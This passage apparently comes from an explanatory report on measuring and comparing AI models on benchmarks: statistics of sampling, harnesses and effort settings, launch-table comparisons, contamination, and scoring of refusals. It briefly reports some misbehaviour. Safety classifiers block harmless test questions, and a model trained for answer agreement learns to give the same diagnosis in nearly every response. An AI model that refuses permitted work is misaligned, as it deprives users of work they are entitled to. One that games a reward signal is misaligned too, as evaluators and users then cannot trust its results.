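Convenience samples are common in published benchmarks. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's makers chose the tasks. Of these benchmarks, 27.0 per cent used convenience sampling and 17.1 per cent used random or stratified sampling. The first figure may be too low, because in the detailed results it covers benchmarks that combined convenience sampling with other methods, and another 12.3 per cent used convenience sampling alone. When two experts reviewed the same paper,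 they agreed only moderately well, so these percentages are approximate.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made of them won't predict how well a model performs with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Adding questions from twenty more years of the exam wouldn't fix this, because they also use numbers chosen for simple arithmetic.

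More than half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, meaning their makers defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from it. This is a sensible way to cover a range, but there is no formula for calculating how far a hand-picked set differs from the tasks left out.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A buyer usually cares more about the difference between two models than about either score. Both models should face the same tasks, because an unusually hard draw then hurts both of them and some of the luck cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) when models A and B each attempt the same n tasks:

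variance of difference = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

Var(A) measures how much A's results vary from task to task. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If each model had its own random set of tasks, the covariance would be zero.

Suppose the two models attempt 500 tasks with these results.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
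| A succeeds | 300 | 50 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 |

Model A scores 70 per cent and model B scores 66 on the same tasks. A reader who sees only these totals would calculate a standard error of 2.9 points for the four-point gap, and could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. Using the task-by-task results reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. The gap is then more than twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that A is better at this kind of task. Reaching the same precision with a separate set of tasks for each model would take about 1,370 tasks per model.

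The same reasoning tells an evaluator how many tasks to draw. By convention, a test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of tasks required is then

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one task) / gap²

If the models get different results on 16 per cent of tasks, as above, the requirement grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

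| True gap between the models | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 |
| 5 points | 490 |
| 3 points | 1,390 |
| 1 point | 12,600 |

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Under the example's assumptions, the variance should be 1/12 rather than the 1/9 he uses, which lowers the answer to about 730. But the example also assumes that a model's score on a question never changes from run to run. Pass-or-fail results from single attempts are noisier, so his advice is still reasonable, though 1,000 questions are too few to detect small gaps.

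### Related tasks carry less information

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. If a model misinterprets the passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in 588 related groups. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a formula that allowed for the groups gave 1.34, about three times as much. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction was only 10 per cent, so the loss of precision depends on how similar the related questions are.

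If each group has m tasks and the results within a group have a correlation of r, then n tasks are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent tasks. A law firm that tests a model on 200 contracts, ten from each of 20 clients, with a correlation of 0.3, has the equivalent of 54. It would do better to draw contracts from more clients.

A whole benchmark can act like one of these groups, because its tasks share an author, a format and a way of grading. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks for agents. They measured the reliability of a ranking as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Adding infinitely many similar tasks to a benchmark would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.10, largely because the data covered only two or three harnesses for each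 benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The statistical model behind this projection assumes that the nine benchmarks were drawn at random from a larger population of similar ones. They weren't, so the exact gain is uncertain. The gain also applies to ranking models across many kinds of agent work. A company that wants a model only for web browsing should use its available tests on browsing tasks.

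### What zero failures can show

Suppose that a model answers 100 dose questions drawn at random without an error. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a model that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions unscathed. In general, if the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

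p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is poor for very small samples. If the clinic's model had answered both dose requests in its original sample correctly, the clinic could have ruled out only failure rates above 78 per cent.

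The trials must also be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions make 3,000 trials, but these are not independent, because a model that knows the drug dose a question asks for will probably get all thirty versions right. A buyer who reads "no failures in 3,000 tests" should ask how many different questions there were.

### Wordings, repeated runs and variants

Users could ask for the same work in many ways, so the wording of a prompt is also a sample, and a test that uses only one wording has a sample of one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that adding tasks can't reduce the error from wording, so confidence intervals that ignore this error become less trustworthy as a benchmark grows.

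For example, suppose a change of wording typically moves a model's score by 2 points, and the model succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks. With 500 tasks and one wording, the true standard error is 2.9 points. With 5,000 tasks and one wording it is still 2.1, though the usual formula would give 0.6. Splitting the original 500 tasks among five wordings, 100 tasks each, lowers the error from 2.9 to 2.2 points without any extra runs.

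The effect of wording varies widely. Messing cites research in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. In his own analysis of the general knowledge test MMLU, however, wording accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variance and the choice of questions for 43 per cent. When three AI models judged whether 141 answers were safe, their disagreements over particular answers made up 44 per cent of the variance, far more than wording did. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, improved on this by only another 3 per cent. Messing recommends a small pilot to find the largest source of error before spending the main budget.

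A model's results also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, which could be luck if they ran each version once.

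Repeating each task reduces this noise, but new tasks usually reduce error more for the same money. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. Running every task twice cuts the variance by a third, while drawing twice as many tasks and running each once cuts it by half. Even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks were drawn.

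Repeating questions makes more sense when new tasks are expensive, or when a model's answers to the same question vary a lot. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, models averaged about 83 per cent both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. An evaluator should therefore add new table questions, but would gain more from repeating the logic questions.

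Some evaluators care about one particular task and need to run it many times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a particular model upgrade on a single task took about 21 runs of each version, while telling coding agents apart took between 39 and 113 runs. But the agents' gains were two-thirds smaller on a later year than on the year they had tuned on. More runs on the original year would have measured the larger gain more precisely, but would not have revealed this drop.

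Changing the details of a task can expose weaknesses that a single version misses. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used puzzles from a benchmark called ARC, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. They asked models to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. They then took 20 rules, leaving out very simple ones, on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests once. When they tested each rule ten more times with fresh examples, the model passed all five tests only 70 per cent of the time on average, and it failed at least once on 15 of the 20 rules. (For the first test, they checked its original program on more examples and didn't ask for a new one.)

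New examples may explain only a small part of that drop. Beger and colleagues chose the rules because the model had passed, so some of those passes were lucky. In two runs of the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 passed 185 and 188 of the 400 tasks but only 146 in both, so it repeated about 78 per cent of its successes. Its score was therefore likely to fall from 100 to somewhere near 78 per cent on any second run. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this randomness from the effect of the new examples.

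The results still show that GPT-5.4 was more reliable on some rules than others, which one test per rule would have hidden. If it had a 70 per cent chance of passing each test on every rule, it would on average have passed all ten rounds on fewer than one of the 20 rules. It did so on five, so it had apparently mastered some rules and was passing others partly by luck. Five different tests of a rule also exposed failures more often than the same test run five times, with at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials compared with 20.2 per cent.

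Analysts have to group these variants and wordings with the original task, or they will count one question many times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together.

### Covering rare cases

A sample that mirrors actual use will contain few rare cases, even if they are the most dangerous ones. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, propose choosing the set of test scenarios that maximises

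α × coverage + β × risk + η × combined pressures − γ × redundancy

Coverage measures how much of the range of situations the set includes, and risk gives priority to situations where failure would have serious consequences. Combined pressures are cases where several difficulties occur together, such as a misleading document and a tight step limit. Redundancy counts against sets with many near-duplicates. The Greek letters set how much each term counts.

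Qi and colleagues describe the formula as a design principle and don't recommend values for these letters. Two evaluators could therefore follow it and test very different things. A high β, for example, could fill the test with disasters that almost never happen. Qi and colleagues say that a score gives the average performance in real use only if each scenario's weight matches how often it occurs. If the evaluator gives dangerous scenarios extra weight, the score assesses risk instead.

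Proportional sampling conflicts less with covering rare cases if the evaluator chooses sample sizes and weights separately. Suppose the clinic tests model A, which gets 99 per cent of letters and appointments right and 80 per cent of doses.

| | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and appointments tested | 198 | 100 |
| Doses tested | 2 | 100 |
| Standard error for doses | 28 points | 4 points |
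| Standard error for success weighted by frequency | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |

With the equal sample, the clinic learns far more about doses and loses very little precision on the overall figure. It has to apply the weights when calculating that figure, because a plain average of the 200 results would be about 89.5 per cent, which is neither the rate in normal use nor a measure of risk.

Weighting doesn't help when nobody knows how often a danger occurs. Qi and colleagues suggest finding such cases in incident reports, collections of past attacks and experts' lists. An evaluator should report results on these cases separately, since any weight in an overall average would be a guess.

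A test designed to cover rare cases can still include too few of them. Qi and colleagues' main test has 100 invented scenarios, including 14 about working within limits and recovering from faults. Nine of the 13 systems they tested made no errors on those 14. If the 14 had been a random sample, a perfect score would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent.

### When a small subset can stand for the whole

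Running a full benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators often run only part of it. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks on ten benchmarks for agents. They used published results to see how close the score on each subset came to the full score. These were the typical errors on SWE-bench Verified, where a fifth is 100 tasks.

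| How the tasks were chosen | Median error |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points |
| In turn from categories such as the software project and the length of the task | 1.8 points |
| By difficulty, as an AI judge rated it on several factors | 25.8 points |

The category method cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47, and its estimate was within 0.8 points of the agent's full score. But it did much worse than random sampling on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, with an error of 13.8 points against 4.2. The method takes one task from each category in turn, starting with the longest, and doesn't weight the results by category size. Its USACO sample included 46 failures, compared with 37 in a random sample, so it had evidently drawn too many hard problems.

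Subsets of difficult tasks help developers find faults to fix, but a model's success rate on them can't stand in for its score on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, an AI judge picked a set in which 53 per cent of the tasks revealed failures, compared with 27 per cent in a random set.

The number of tasks in a subset matters more than the percentage of the benchmark it covers. A random fifth of a 50-task airline customer-service test contains only ten tasks, and its typical error was 10.8 points. A subset large enough for a rough estimate may still be too small to separate two models with similar scores. With 100 tasks given to both models and the rate of disagreement used earlier, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

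Hardy and colleagues' figures suggest that a small test can rank agents fairly well if its tasks are spread widely across benchmarks. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Many models close together in the ranking would remain indistinguishable, as they were with all the data.

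Some organisations drop whole benchmarks and keep the rest. *Metritocracy*, by Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, gives two definitions of a representative smaller collection. One requires that a model that ranks highly on enough of the original benchmarks also ranks highly on some of those kept. If there are 100 benchmarks and the evaluator sets a group size of ten, a model that comes first on 23 of them must come first on at least two of those kept, one for each full group of ten. The same applies to finishing in the top two, the top three and so on. The smaller collection can still overstate a model's performance, because the rule allows a model to come first on every benchmark kept.

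The other definition limits errors in both directions. If a model comes first on 20 per cent of the full collection and the permitted error is 4 points, it must come first on between 16 and 24 per cent of the smaller one. Procaccia and colleagues proved that for m models and a permitted error of ε, a collection of at most

log(2m) / ε²

benchmarks can always satisfy this. For 20 models and an error of 10 points, the formula gives 369 benchmarks, which is more than most evaluators have to begin with. Real collections may need far fewer, because the formula allows for the worst case. Either guarantee covers only the models whose rankings the evaluator used to choose the collection, so a new model with unusual strengths could do much better or worse on it than on the full set.

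## Giving each model the same conditions

Two models can attempt the same tasks under different conditions. If one scores higher because it had a longer time limit or three extra attempts, readers who see only the scores will attribute the difference to the model itself. An evaluator therefore has to equalise, or at least report, the prompt, tools, harness, reasoning effort, time, money, number of attempts and preparation. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Preparation is how much a model's developers have trained it or set it up for the kind of task in the test.

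### One model, different scores

The clearest evidence that conditions matter comes from tests of the same model under different conditions. Several appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, a non-profit. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The other two benchmarks in the table concern computer security. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and the newest edition of ExploitBench measures whether it can turn recently discovered browser flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

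| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Astra at high effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Effort, from low to maximum | Astra in the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Attempts, from one to four | Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Fewer runs stopped by a limit on turns | Sol, newest ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Sol solved 55.9 per cent of SRE-Bench tasks with one attempt at each and 68.7 per cent with four. A company that gave its own model four attempts and a rival's model one could therefore show a 13-point lead even if the two models were identical. Extra attempts help most when failures are due to chance. If Sol had had a 55.9 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, four independent attempts would have produced at least one success on about 96 per cent of tasks. Its actual score was much lower, so it must have kept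 failing at the same tasks.

The same limit can affect models differently. OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 5.5 per cent for Sol and 39.0 per cent for Astra, but explained in a footnote that Sol's score was an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers wouldn't face. If Sol's score is taken as 11.5 per cent, Astra's is about three and a half times as high instead of seven times. Time limits have a similar effect. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, and Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75. A 40-minute limit would probably have widened that gap, while a table without times wouldn't show that Astra was faster.

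Prompts are easier to overlook. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message that told it to avoid creating excessive test files and to follow the project's conventions. The message resembled one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI said it hadn't optimised the message for the test. This is a reasonable way to test Codex, but OpenAI mentioned the message only for Astra, so readers can't tell how much of Astra's lead over Sol (53.3 against 47.5 per cent on the main set) came from the instructions.

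Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built separate programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The effect of one condition can depend on another. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness but only 1.9 in the harness that produced the 99.9 per cent score. Some of these differences may be luck, because ARC Prize runs each configuration once. In the standard harness, for example, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

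### The launches of September 2026

In early September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a new model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected the scores that the companies had announced on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark: 75.4 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores didn't come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

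DeepSWE has a public leaderboard with common conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, says every current entry runs through the whole set of tasks four times, in the same harness and at a stated effort. Meta took its rivals' scores from this leaderboard but ran Muse Spark itself. As of 4 September, the leaderboard had no entry for Meta's score, according to Tenten (2026). Meta may well have made a better coding model, but a different harness could easily account for its 1.3-point lead over Astra. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points just by changing the software around it.

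The companies' tables also gave different scores for the same models on tests of the same name.

| Model and test | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Part of the OSWorld difference arises because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took Claude's scores under the official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had used. Marie suspects that the much larger differences on AutomationBench come from the benchmark version, the harness, the tools, the budget, the scoring or a mixture of these. Opus 5 beats Sol in all three tables, but a reader who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus 5's from Anthropic would put Sol 20 points ahead.

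Companies make such mixtures themselves. Google said that most of its figures for other companies' models came from those companies. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeats three scores that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Marie doesn't object to this, since a published score may be fairer to a rival than a new run in an unfamiliar setup. He does complain that the new model often gets the latest harness, the highest effort and careful tuning, while its competitors may appear with older or less favourable results.

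One defence against this is to report the better score when a rival has more than one. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier version of the model, Meta said that it used the highest effort for every model and reported either a competitor's own score or Meta's reproduction, whichever was better. This removes the temptation to test a rival badly, but it doesn't make the conditions equal. It may even favour the rival, whose own score could come from a setup that Meta's model never had.

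### Astra's 99.9 per cent

The most widely spread comparison from these launches was Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 against Sol's 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's launch table includes both figures and a score of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra's score came from its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use more closely. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 have no footnote. ARC Prize confirms that Astra scored 99.9 per cent in this harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter, but no higher than 62.7 per cent in its standard harness.

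Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the official harness, as OpenAI had explained five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and replace a long record with a summary (compaction). When OpenAI turned on both features for the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much.

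OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that 7.8 per cent understated Sol when it printed the figure next to Astra's. In the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points, not 92. Astra is still far better than Sol at these games in either case, and the headline of *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with the same two features, though on a different set of games, so the harness alone can't have produced Astra's score. TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had printed the two figures without the caveat.

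The comparison with Opus 5 is less reliable. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reported that Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, against the listed 30.16. Strands Agents ran this test itself and used a different harness from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equal. It does show that a reader can conclude little from the scores of 99.9 and 30.2 when only one of the models had a harness suited to the task.

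### The same setup or each model's best

An evaluator can reasonably run every model in the same harness, to compare them under fixed conditions, or run each model in the harness that suits it best, to find the best it can do. A researcher tracking progress in models will usually want the same harness for all, while a company choosing a product will usually want the best one for each.

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to test every model under the same conditions. The harness gives each model the information needed to solve the games and lets it decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize argues that a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to succeed this way, whoever made it. But a minimal harness still favors some models over others. When the harness deletes stored reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than one that writes everything in its notes.

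OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings that customers get. A programmer who uses Sol in Codex has compaction and stored reasoning, so a score without them doesn't measure the product that the programmer uses. But a model's score then depends partly on how long someone spent looking for the best setup, and a well-funded developer can tune its own harness for weeks and try a rival's model only once. The tuning may also help only on the test it was designed for. According to Noqta, a technology website, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one ARC-AGI-3 game and zero on another with a harness designed around particular games.

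François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a rule that addresses much of this problem. According to Noqta, he would forbid harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general settings that any paying developer can turn on. An evaluator can strengthen this rule by asking each maker to choose its model's settings before seeing the test tasks, and by giving every model the same amount of tuning.

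Testing one model in a common harness and another in its own shows neither which is better in the same setup nor which is better at its best. Suppose model A scores 70 in a common harness and 75 in its own, while model B scores 60 in the common harness and 80 in its own. A leads by ten points when both use the common harness, and B leads by five when each uses its own. A launch table with B in its own harness and A in the common one would show B ahead by ten. ARC Prize has decided to label standard and Provider Adapter results and report them separately, which is better than picking one rule for every reader.

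Spending is harder to equalise than software. ARC Prize's policy is to spend at most $10,000 on a run, but all 12 Astra runs in its table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. If ARC Prize held any other model to the limit, that model's runs had a smaller budget than Astra's. The policy would be more useful if the results page stated which runs were exempt.

### Comparing models that differ in price

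A model that scores slightly higher at ten times the price isn't better for every buyer. To compare models that differ in price, an evaluator can run each at several levels of effort and plot its score against its cost per task. Buyers can then see which model scores highest within their budget, or which is the cheapest that reaches the score they need. A model is on the chart's frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money.

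Comparing only top scores can hide large differences in cost. On GDPx, the benchmark of commercially valuable fields described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had the third-highest score in early November 2026. It wasn't among the six models on the frontier that Kan and colleagues drew, so at least one model did as well or better for less money. The frontier included the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, but also GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which scored less than half as high and cost far less. These charts go out of date quickly. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer models made up nearly the whole frontier, with DeepSeek's model barely remaining on it at the cheap end.

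OpenAI's launch scores are the highest each model reached at any effort level. A customer who runs the model at a lower setting to save money may get much worse results. Lower effort can also cost more overall. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra cost $38,166 at low effort, compared with $26,098 at maximum, and scored less than a third as high. This is probably because a model that hasn't understood a game makes many more moves, and the tester pays for each one.

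A fixed budget can also reverse a comparison based on single attempts. Suppose model A costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while model B costs $1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. For $4, a user can run B four times and get at least one success 87 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. B is the better buy for a programmer whose software tests can identify the working version. The extra attempts don't help if the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, or if B fails at the same tasks each time, as Sol often did on SRE-Bench.

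Cost figures depend on conditions too. ARC Prize uses public retail prices, which anyone can check but large customers may not pay. Astra's fast mode offers up to twice the speed at twice the price, so a fair comparison of speed has to state what the user paid. None of these figures includes the time people spend checking the work.

### Leaked answers and familiar tasks

Even with an identical harness and budget, one model may have been trained more on tasks like those in the benchmark. The extreme case is contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's own tasks and the score partly measures memory. Suppose two equally able models can each solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, but one has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the benchmark. It will score 100 per cent on that fifth and about 60 per cent on the rest, or 68 per cent overall, which is eight points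 higher than the other model.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified checked whether models had memorized its tasks. GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details of each task, while another model judged how much they revealed. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and solution, including line numbers. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI also checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't revealed too much to the other models.

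This kind of search can show that a model saw a task in training, but not how many points that added to its score. A leak can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. For example, one task could be passed only with a setting called "edit_only", which the description never clearly required. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software in question, had introduced this setting around version 4.1. A programmer who had read Django's release notes would also have known that.

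New tasks avoid the problem for a while. OpenAI built the latest ExploitBench from flaws found between June and August 2026 because it was concerned that models had seen older ones. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original benchmark and 39 per cent on the new edition. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop can't be attributed to leaked answers alone. ARC Prize keeps its main set of games private and bars companies from keeping them, though it accepts that sending games to outside servers could leak some of them over time.

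Practice on similar questions can raise a model's test score even if none of the test questions leaked into its training. Developers train on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coding exercises, and some use far more of them than others do. This is legitimate, and it benefits a buyer who will use the model as it comes. But a buyer who plans to train the model further on their firm's own work needs to know which model will be best after that training. A weaker model may score higher at first only because its developers happened to prepare it for that kind of question.

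### Training every model before the test

The remedy is to prepare all the models in the same way before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 training examples. For each pairing of a model with a benchmark, they trained the model on the benchmark's examples at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and tested that version on the benchmark. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

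They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. To measure this they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

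The extra training raised the average tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 disagree about which model is better in roughly 440 of those pairs, compared with roughly 220 at a tau of 0.76. The improvement was especially large for NQ-Open, a question-answering test whose average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, but their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

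Zhang and colleagues found partial evidence that fine-tuning does more than make all models look alike. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025. Among models without the usual training to follow instructions, those that predicted text best also tended to do best on the benchmarks after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The later ranking therefore reflected something already in those models. For models trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, as one would expect if that training improves answers but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

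The result covers a limited range of models and tests. No model had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading commercial models are believed to be far larger. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, which is very different from running an agent for several hours. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. That is understandable, but it removes some of the cases in which the method might have done worst.

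The method is hard to apply when benchmarks have no training examples, as with many newer ones, or when companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. Most importantly, it measures a model's potential after training, not its performance as sold, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. Better agreement between tests is also relevant to whether a single index can represent a model, but only for users who intend to train the model.

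*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a method that replaces the training set with a single question whose answer is known. The model first trains on that question, with a reward for answering correctly, and so learns what form an answer should take. It then trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It answers each one 32 times and is rewarded for the answers that agree with the majority.

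Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on the test questions introduces the same leak that the method is meant to correct. They trained some models on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. The practice question is essential. When they skipped it on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its responses, because giving the same answer every time ensured that its answers agreed with each other.

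They then compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher, but the gap almost vanished once every model had received the same practice. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. They are probably right, but the published scores came from several papers, so differences in testing methods may have contributed to the gap. One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage after practice. Its makers had trained it on the output of a stronger model, and it may really have learned to reason better.

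This version of the method is also faster. On one small model and one benchmark, it took 6.6 times as long as running the test alone, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a training set. It isn't suited to writing code, because two correct programs can look so different that a majority vote means little. Wang and Heckel also haven't tried it on agents. So neither method can yet correct the kind of comparison that companies made in September 2026.

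### When a model refuses

Some models refuse to attempt part of a test. Developers add safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and these also block some harmless work. An evaluator has to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure, treat it as a missing answer, or test a different version of the model.

OpenAI handled Claude's refusals in three ways in its launch table. On a health benchmark, it let Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. On a hacking test, it substituted scores from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. It left Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refused most of the questions. OpenAI disclosed this in footnotes, but one column of the table still combines results from more than one system. OpenAI had also run Astra's hacking tests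 without the safeguards that customers would meet, so an ordinary customer could not have obtained either company's hacking score.

The way a tester scores refusals can decide a model's rank in a single field while barely changing its overall score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the earlier Claude Fable 5, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the second-best result. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 per cent and came 94th. Its score across all of Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14 to 74.92, so a biologist would have learned almost nothing from the overall score about whether to use the model.

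Kan and colleagues published two GDPx rankings to deal with the same problem. The main one covers all eleven fields and gives no credit for tasks a model refuses. The other leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where classifiers sometimes intervene. Its late November version also gives partial credit in law and finance, where almost every model had scored zero because only completely correct answers counted.

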